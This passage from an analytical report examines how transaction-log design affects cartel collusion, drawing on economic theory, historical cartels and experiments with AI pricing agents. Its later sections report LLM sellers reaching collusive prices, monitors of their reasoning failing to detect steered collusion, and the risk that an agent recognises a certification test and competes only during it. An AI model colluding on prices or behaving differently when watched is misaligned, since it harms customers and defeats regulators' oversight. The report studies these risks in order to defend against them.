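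The operator could also show the full comments only to the two parties and whoever settles the dispute, and publish just the category. Or it could publish a summary in its own words, which would remove any signal in the carrier's choice of wording. But an accurate summary might still include number 125, Monday Street.

### Letting somebody else fill in the field

A carrier can't hide a message in a field it doesn't fill in. The shipper could confirm when the goods arrived, or the operator could get the arrival time from a tracking device in the van. The operator would also decide when to publish the record.

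Shippers are not entirely reliable either. Some may falsely report a delay to get a refund. A rival can pose as a shipper, pay 120 for a delivery and then file a complaint that contains a signal. It could also use the complaint to explain a punishment, as American did with its footnote codes. The ERC-8004 registry requires no purchase and accepts huge numbers as ratings, so a single rating there could contain a price and a date at almost no cost.

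A neutral operator is a better choice for facts it can measure, such as arrival times. A tracking device can't show who scratched a sofa, though, and investigating every complaint would be expensive. The operator could accept the shipper's entry when the carrier agrees with it and send only contested cases to an arbitrator, who would choose the category. But two colluding carriers, one posing as the shipper, would never contest an entry, so the operator should also check a random sample of undisputed entries.

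Even if carriers fill in nothing, they can signal through their actions, as the bidders did when they retaliated without codes. For example, a carrier could deliver late on purpose on an agreed day, but it would have to pay refunds and might lose customers.

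## When collusion survives without shared records

A log that withholds information weakens a cartel only if the members need that information and can't get it elsewhere. Stigler's theory suggests they need it, because a cartel has to notice secret price cuts. But some cartels hid figures from their own members, and others relied on sales reports that members could falsify. Pricing algorithms may even reach high prices without any agreement.

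### Cartels that keep their members in the dark

In the 1990s, a cartel of makers of isostatic graphite, a material for electrodes and semiconductors, passed a calculator around at its meetings in Italy. Each company secretly added its own sales, and everyone saw only the total. Each could then work out its own market share but not anyone else's. The cartel was already illegal, so its members can't have hidden their individual sales to comply with the law.

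*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) offers one explanation for why collusion can survive without shared records. In its model, each firm has a home market that it can supply more cheaply than its rivals can, and demand in each market changes over time. The firms earn most if each charges the monopoly price at home and stays out of the other markets. More information can help them detect firms that break this arrangement and set better prices at home, but it can also show a firm which rival's market would be most profitable to enter.

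Suppose each of the five carriers has a home region with 1,000 deliveries a week. A delivery costs the home carrier 100 and an outsider 105. The home carrier charges 140 when demand is strong and 120 when it is weak. One carrier thinks about invading the other four regions, and it knows that demand is strong in two of them. Last week's records would show it which two:

| What the invader has seen | Its best prices | Deliveries won | Gain |
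|---|---|---|---|
| No records | Just under 140 everywhere | 2,000 | 70,000 |
| Last week's records | Just under 140 in strong regions, just under 120 in weak ones | 4,000 | 100,000 |

If the resulting price war would cost the invader 90,000, the invasion pays only if it has seen the records.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, under strict conditions, better information never makes it easier for firms to sustain an agreement to keep to their home markets, and can make it harder. A firm must always notice when another enters its home market, and must be able to choose its best home price without knowing about demand elsewhere. In the main version, firms also know one another's costs, and a signal about one price doesn't directly reveal anything else. Under these conditions, a firm can use information about other markets only to cheat.

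Transparency can still help the cartel when these conditions fail. If intruders might go unnoticed, the cartel does best with a moderate amount of information. It does best with less when demand changes slowly, because old figures are then a better guide to where to attack. A moderate amount can also be best if knowing conditions elsewhere helps a firm set its home price, and patient firms can then share more. Sugaya and Wolitzky also cite their separate result that full transparency is best for colluding firms in some standard models without home markets. The original five carriers compete for the same shippers, so they are probably closer to those models than to the graphite makers.

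Patience also matters, because a carrier that expects to stay in the market has millions in future cartel profit to lose, so neither 70,000 nor 100,000 would tempt it to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky also found an example where transparency hurts a cartel even though demand never changes. Their proof covers only firms that value next period's profit at 14.8 to 14.9 per cent of this period's.

The evidence from real cartels is suggestive at best. Of four European cartels that relied heavily on combined figures, three also divided up markets or customers, compared with ten of 20 other cartels. The four may have combined their figures simply because members were more willing to hand over their sales figures if rivals would see only the total. They still shared that total, which can sometimes reveal a price cut.

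Still, hiding prices in the log would do little to stop a cartel that divides territories, because each member can detect cheating by spotting a rival in its own territory. Copper plumbing tubes in Europe had to carry a national certification label until at least 1995, which made foreign tubes easy to spot. A carrier that had the islands to itself would notice a rival's van just as easily.

### A bid kept secret from the losers

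A ring of builders in the Japanese town of Kumatori hid information for a similar reason. Its members took turns winning the town's construction contracts, while the others deliberately bid too high. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) uses court records to study an August 2006 auction for rebuilding a public housing complex. The project was about 17.5 times the size of the ring's average job, so the losers had an unusually strong reason to cheat.

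The ring had chosen Imakatsu Construction to win. Two weeks before the auction, an employee of the builders' association collected the other firms' project documents, which made it hard for them to estimate costs. The losers normally learned their bids two days before an auction, but this time they found out on the day, from a slip of paper showing a figure above 700 million yen. Nobody told them Imakatsu's bid. Imakatsu bid 630 million, and the others bid between 705 and 723 million. The gap between the two lowest bids was 11.4 per cent of the town's maximum price, against an average of 0.94 per cent in other auctions. According to the court, the ring chose the high losing bids to make the winning one hard to guess.

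Suppose a loser's future in the ring is worth 20 million yen, and the job allows a profit of up to 30 million. If the losers know the winning bid, the winner can't aim for more than 20 million, because a loser would undercut it and take the job. If the bid is secret, the winner can choose its profit at random between 20 and 30 million. It can weight the choice so that a loser aiming for 25 million would win only 80 per cent of the time, and one aiming for just under 30 million only two-thirds of the time. Cheating then earns 20 million on average, no more than staying loyal. The winner's profit averages about 28 million.

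This is only one auction, but the court's account of the motive makes it stronger evidence than the bids alone would be. The ring needed secrecy only before the bids went in. In the model Kawai and colleagues use, everyone sees the bids afterwards, so the ring can punish a loser that cheated. Keeping bids secret until an auction closes therefore doesn't weaken a ring like this, but keeping them secret afterwards might.

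### Talk in place of records

Cartel members without reliable records can tell each other how much they sold. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because they cost nothing to send and nobody can verify them. Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, analysed cheap talk in Stigler's setting, where sellers can't see their rivals' prices or sales. They found conditions under which sellers who talk can collude almost perfectly, with profits close to a monopolist's (Awaya and Krishna, *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion*, 2014), while sellers who don't talk always fall well short of that.

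Messages can be informative even if anyone can lie. Suppose two carriers charge the same price, and their good and bad weeks coincide 90 per cent of the time. At the end of each week, both report simultaneously whether it was good. If one secretly cuts its price, it can no longer infer from its own sales how the other is doing, so whatever it reports, the chance of a mismatch rises from 10 to 50 per cent. Those are the same odds as for the noisy weekly price signal in the section on delays, so a price war that costs 40,000 is again enough to deter the cut. A loyal carrier has no reason to lie, because a false report would almost certainly cause a mismatch.

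*Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) extends the analysis beyond cartels. When players monitor each other poorly and cannot talk, their payoffs stay close to what they could achieve in a single round, similar to the result of the theorem on private signals. Talking sometimes lets them get nearly everything that full cooperation would give them. Hiding records may therefore do little to prevent collusion if sellers can phone each other.

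The lysine cartel worked roughly like this in the early 1990s. Five producers of this animal feed additive had sales quotas, and each month they phoned or mailed their sales figures to Kanji Mimoto, an employee of the Japanese member Ajinomoto. He turned the figures into "scorecards" for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had sold too much had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, about 5 per cent of its 1992 quota, but Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, consider the agreement largely successful. The citric acid cartel used similar rules. In November 1991 its members decided that one company had to buy 7,000 tons from another, and it seems to have done so.

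Harrington and Skrzypacz wanted to know why a company would admit to sales when doing so costs it money. Suppose the five carriers pay each other 16 per delivery, as in the earlier example, and the price cutter reports only 1,000 of its 2,000 deliveries. It saves 16,000, but the five reports add up to only 4,000. If weekly demand always stays between 4,800 and 5,200, the others know somebody lied, and they can threaten to end the cartel when this happens. If demand often drops to 3,750, they might think demand was weak that week. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that honest reports and high prices can last if total demand isn't too volatile.

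The method also predates computers. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country that exceeded its quota paid 4 dollars into a common fund for each excess ton, and a country that fell short received 2 dollars for each ton below its quota.

Forcing cartel members to talk to each other is still worthwhile, because talk leaves evidence. Competition law punishes explicit agreements but mostly lets firms follow each other's prices if they haven't agreed to do so. Cartel members can also report the cartel in return for leniency. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the truck maker MAN, which avoided a European fine of around 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel it belonged to. If a log lets sellers watch each other silently, there may be no calls to trace and no agreement for anyone to confess.

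### Sellers run by algorithms

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that used Q-learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Idowu and colleagues report that these programs systematically learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating or being programmed to collude. But the programs started by choosing prices at random, which could deter real firms from using them.

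Language models start with knowledge from their training. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told agents based on GPT-4 to maximise profit, and the agents reached collusive prices if they could keep written notes between rounds. Weaker models struggled to do so.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested models that reason before they answer, without giving them a notebook. In most of the experiments, two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make. In the table, a profit gain of 0 means competitive profits, and 1 means the profits of a monopoly:

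| Sellers and their instructions | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.93 | 1 |
| Two DeepSeek sellers, maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| Two DeepSeek sellers, also avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 ± 0.28 |
| Three DeepSeek sellers, maximise profit | 1.55 | 0.15 ± 0.09 |
| Two GPT-5.4 sellers, maximise profit | 1.55 | 0.20 ± 0.16 |
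| Two GPT-5.4 sellers, also avoid collusion | 1.47 | 0.00 ± 0.04 |

When the DeepSeek sellers were told to avoid collusion, customers paid more and the sellers probably earned less. The same instruction worked almost perfectly on GPT-5.4, so the failure may reflect the limits of a small model more than a general problem with AI sellers. Fines from another copy of DeepSeek acting as a regulator didn't reliably help. Syrnikov and colleagues had more success in 2026 in a game where sellers choose output instead of prices, but profits still stayed above the competitive level.

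High prices don't prove that the sellers were colluding, because a seller can also overcharge by mistake. When the DeepSeek model was the only seller and had to maximise profit, it charged 2.14 on average and earned 72 per cent of the maximum. When told to maximise demand instead, it charged 1.92 and earned more. Some of the high prices with two sellers may have come from the same mistake.

The experiments also don't show that AI sellers can collude without records. Every prompt, following those of Fish and colleagues, listed the competitor's exact price in each past round, as a complete and immediate price log would. The DeepSeek sellers colluded about as much when demand varied randomly by up to 50 per cent, but they could still read the competitor's price.

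Hiding that price might make little difference in a game this simple. A seller that charges 1.50 sells 51 units if its rival charges 1.55 and 42 if its rival charges 1.45, so it could learn to infer the rival's price from its own sales. If demand also varied by 15 per cent either way, sales of 45 units could result from either price, and hiding the price might matter a lot. The most useful experiment for a log designer would hide rivals' prices, make demand random and then reveal one field of the log at a time.

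### Certifying the agents

Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal collusion. The researchers tested this by "steering" the DeepSeek model, which means changing its internal activity directly. The profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, depending on the direction and strength of the change. But a model that read the sellers' reasoning always estimated the chance of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent, and six other models also failed to track the change.

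The paper therefore proposes that agents be certified through behavioural tests before they make market decisions. Examiners would keep the tests off the public internet, change them often, pit agents against many kinds of competitor, and judge them by their prices and profits. Changing the approved prompt or model would void the certificate. The paper doesn't design a complete test, and it warns that an agent might recognise the test and compete only during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emission limits only in the laboratory. A regulator with access to the full log could check for this by comparing an agent's prices before and after certification. But the regulator would have to estimate the competitive price, which researchers can calculate exactly only in a simulation.

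### Copies of the same model

If all five carriers use the same model, their agents may choose the same price without watching one another. Suppose each agent reads the same fuel costs and demand forecast and concludes that shippers will pay 120. No log rule would change that conclusion. The experiments can't show how often this happens, because the two copies always saw each other's prices.

Without monitoring, though, only the agents' shared habits keep the carriers at 120. If one owner switches to a different model or tells its agent to charge 118, the owner gains 16,000 a week and nobody punishes it. A log that published the 118 would let the other agents respond at once. Hiding prices therefore wouldn't stop identical agents from starting at a high price, but it would protect the first carrier to undercut that price.

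### Where a log would be the main source of monitoring

Log rules matter most in markets where sellers would otherwise have trouble watching each other. Danish concrete was such a market before the authority published prices, and German petrol was not. An operator can look for these differences:

| Feature of the market | The log adds little for a cartel | The log could be its main source |
|---|---|---|
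| Prices | On public display or sold by a data company | In private quotes |
| Customers | Divided by territory or by name | Open to every seller |
| A seller's own sales | Steady, so a loss stands out | Erratic, so a loss proves little |
| Contact between sellers | Regular meetings or a shared adviser | Little or none |
| Pricing software | The same for most sellers | Different for each seller |

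The operator can estimate how much sellers learn about price cuts from their own sales. In the original example, a price cut takes 250 of each rival's 1,000 weekly jobs. Suppose a rival suspects a cut whenever it gets fewer than 875 jobs. If its weekly jobs normally vary with a standard deviation of 50, it will detect 99.4 per cent of cuts and wrongly suspect one in 0.6 per cent of other weeks. If the standard deviation is 500, those figures are 60 and 40 per cent, so it learns almost nothing. In that market, a log with job counts or prices would give a cartel the information it needs to detect cuts.

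Large secret discounts, like those the Danish plants gave, are another sign that sellers can't watch each other well. An operator could confidentially ask a sample of shippers what they pay compared with the usual quote. If many get discounts that other carriers don't know about, publishing prices would put those discounts at risk.

The danger also depends on whether a cartel could form. Idowu and colleagues list conditions that make cartels easier to form, including a small group of sellers who deal with each other repeatedly, high stakes, barriers to new entrants and weak outside oversight. A market with hundreds of small carriers and easy entry can probably tolerate a more detailed log than one with five carriers. An operator should check these conditions again when carriers merge or adopt the same pricing software, because either change could make a safe log unsafe.
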